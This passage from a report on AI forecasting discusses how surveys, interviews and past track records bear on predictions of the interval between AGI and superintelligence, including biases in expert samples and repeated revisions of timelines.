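*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about the field. The latest AI Impacts survey may also be biased in the opposite direction, because it probably under-represents the researchers who see the strongest systems first. It sampled people who published at six leading venues in 2023, and the companies with the most advanced models publish there less and less.

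The most alarming forecasts come from a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". It also quotes Kokotajlo and Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board. Even the people who worry most about AI usually think the extreme risks are a few years away.

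Several of these people changed their minds because of the same METR report, from which Anthropic removed the most important evidence. Their agreement therefore counts for less than if they had reached their views independently. If METR's estimate is too high, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI would go from assistant to autonomous AI developer but disagreed about what would happen next, which is when the interval between an expert-level AGI and ASI would begin. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. The public might then learn of AGI late and see a shorter interval than the real one.

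### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow, but recent ones have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with actual progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the result, but he also judges his own forecasts too slow.

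In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. By November 2026, AI systems had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem as the Clay Institute states it and had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although the institute has not yet accepted either proof.

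Forecasters have also changed direction repeatedly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of people who had answered AI Impacts in 2016. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas later surveys found it moving earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while his team was writing the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His group's forecasts shortened further in November.

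Experts who predicted that new AI abilities would arrive later than they did aren't necessarily overestimating the time between AGI and ASI too. They could be right that the last skills, such as judging research or learning from experience, will take a long time. Nobody has observed this interval, so no forecaster has a track record on it, and Metaculus can't score its users' answers until both systems exist.
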